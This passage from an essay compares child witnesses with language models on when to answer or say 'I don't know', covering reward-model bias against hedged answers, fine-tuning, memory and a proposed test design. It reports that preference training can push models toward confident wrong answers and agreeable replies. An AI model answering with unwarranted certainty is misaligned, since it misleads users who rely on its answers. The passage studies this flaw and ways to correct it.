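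However, every question in the experiment had an answer. People have a reason to be disappointed by "I'm unable to answer" when an answer exists, and they might react differently to a reply that pointed out a false premise in their question. The participants also weren't told which answers were wrong and had nothing to lose by believing them. A dog owner who was told the wrong dose would probably be less satisfied after finding out.

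The data used in preference training show a similar dislike of doubt, but no liking for emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared replies that human raters had chosen with replies they had rejected. Raters disliked hedging, and emphatic expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected replies. A plain answer that leaves out any doubt therefore has an advantage over both a hedged answer and an emphatic one.

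Developers usually pass such judgments on through a reward model, a second model trained to predict which reply people would prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, and was biased against hedged ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers added random confidence ratings to replies, and reward models tended to favor the replies with high ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that the problem has persisted, since all the reward models in that study rated a direct wrong answer above a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was the one that expressed uncertainty, their accuracy at ranking answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

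*One Bias After Another* shows that much of this can be corrected. After the adjustment, reward models still favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but favoured uncertain answers where they had ranked the plain ones wrongly. Preference training doesn't always reduce abstention either. It increased correct abstention in the Tülu models. Good examples of abstaining in the training data may outweigh the raters' general dislike of it.

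A child may want an adult's approval and worry about losing it. Nobody has established that models have anything comparable, and preference training can make agreeable answers more likely even without such a motive.

### Differences in learning and memory

Ground rules given to a child, like a prompt given to a model, apply to one conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes the model for every later user. The closest childhood counterpart to fine-tuning may be upbringing, which Okanda thinks makes Japanese and Hungarian children more willing to say "I don't know". We can't expect a few minutes of ground rules to have the same effect.

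Children and models also get very different amounts of practice. A child typically gets one or two practice questions before an interview, such as what is in the interviewer's pocket, while each of Shi and colleagues' models had about 4,000 unanswerable problems to learn from. Brief practice did not improve children's accounts, but that is little evidence about whether fine-tuning will work. Success with thousands of scored problems also doesn't show that a child would benefit from a third practice question.

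Child witnesses and models also answer from different kinds of memory. A child in an interview reports something they saw, and can sometimes recall where they were standing or whether a man's wrist was visible. A model usually answers from what it retained of a large body of text, with no record of learning the fact on a particular occasion. The comparison is closer when the model answers from a document supplied with the question, because it can then check whether the detail was there, like a child who has just heard a story.

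Similar behaviour in people and models can have different causes. People who are less sure of their opinions are more easily swayed by the wording of a survey question, but *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found no such link in seven of nine models, though these models are now old. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), tests of metacognition can make self-knowledge look better than it is in both people and models, if the task is easy or if they judge an answer by how readily it comes to mind. Tests of models also have sources of error that researchers studying people don't usually have to consider.

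### Does the comparison add anything?

A sceptic could accept all these likenesses and still find the comparison useless. Engineers already have a theory of selective prediction, in which a system estimates the chance that its answer is right and answers only when that chance is high enough. They can describe the effects of permission and penalties in terms of coverage, risk, response criterion and discrimination, without mentioning children. Neither Zhang and colleagues, who compared filters with abstention training, nor Damani and colleagues, who designed a reward for accurate confidence, needed developmental psychology. Perhaps any respondent that must choose between answering and abstaining would show the same patterns. If so, the comparison adds no predictions, and it makes readers more likely to imagine embarrassment or deference in a model.

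The sceptic is probably right about choosing a reward or setting a threshold. But selective prediction starts from an estimate of confidence and doesn't explain why that estimate is high or low. A model might answer because the question offered options, because the user seemed to expect an answer, or because the prompt contained a familiar name. All three would look like a low threshold or misplaced confidence, but each would need a different remedy.

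Child researchers have spent decades separating such causes. Waterman and colleagues varied the format of a question and whether the interviewer had seen the event. Howie and colleagues gave some children an innocent reason for the repetition of a question. McWilliams and colleagues counted corrections of a false premise separately from "I don't know" answers, and so found a drawback of their instructions that they would have missed by recording only abstentions.

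Researchers have begun to draw on psychology when testing models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) is based on a 1990 account by Nelson and Narens, which distinguishes monitoring one's knowledge from using that information to guide behavior. Its creators know of no earlier language-model benchmark explicitly designed around that account. The example supports borrowing from psychology in general more than from child research in particular, and some of the controls in the child studies are simply good experimental practice.

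Rohwer and colleagues' experiment with toys suggests a way to test whether a model weighs the risk of error or mistakes a ready answer for knowledge. The test could use passages that name two, three, five or ten people who might have taken some keys, without saying who did. A model that weighed the risk should abstain more often as the list grew, while one that treated having a name available as knowing the answer would respond with a name about as often each time. Matching passages that identified the culprit would show whether longer lists simply made the model abstain more often, even when the passage gave the answer.
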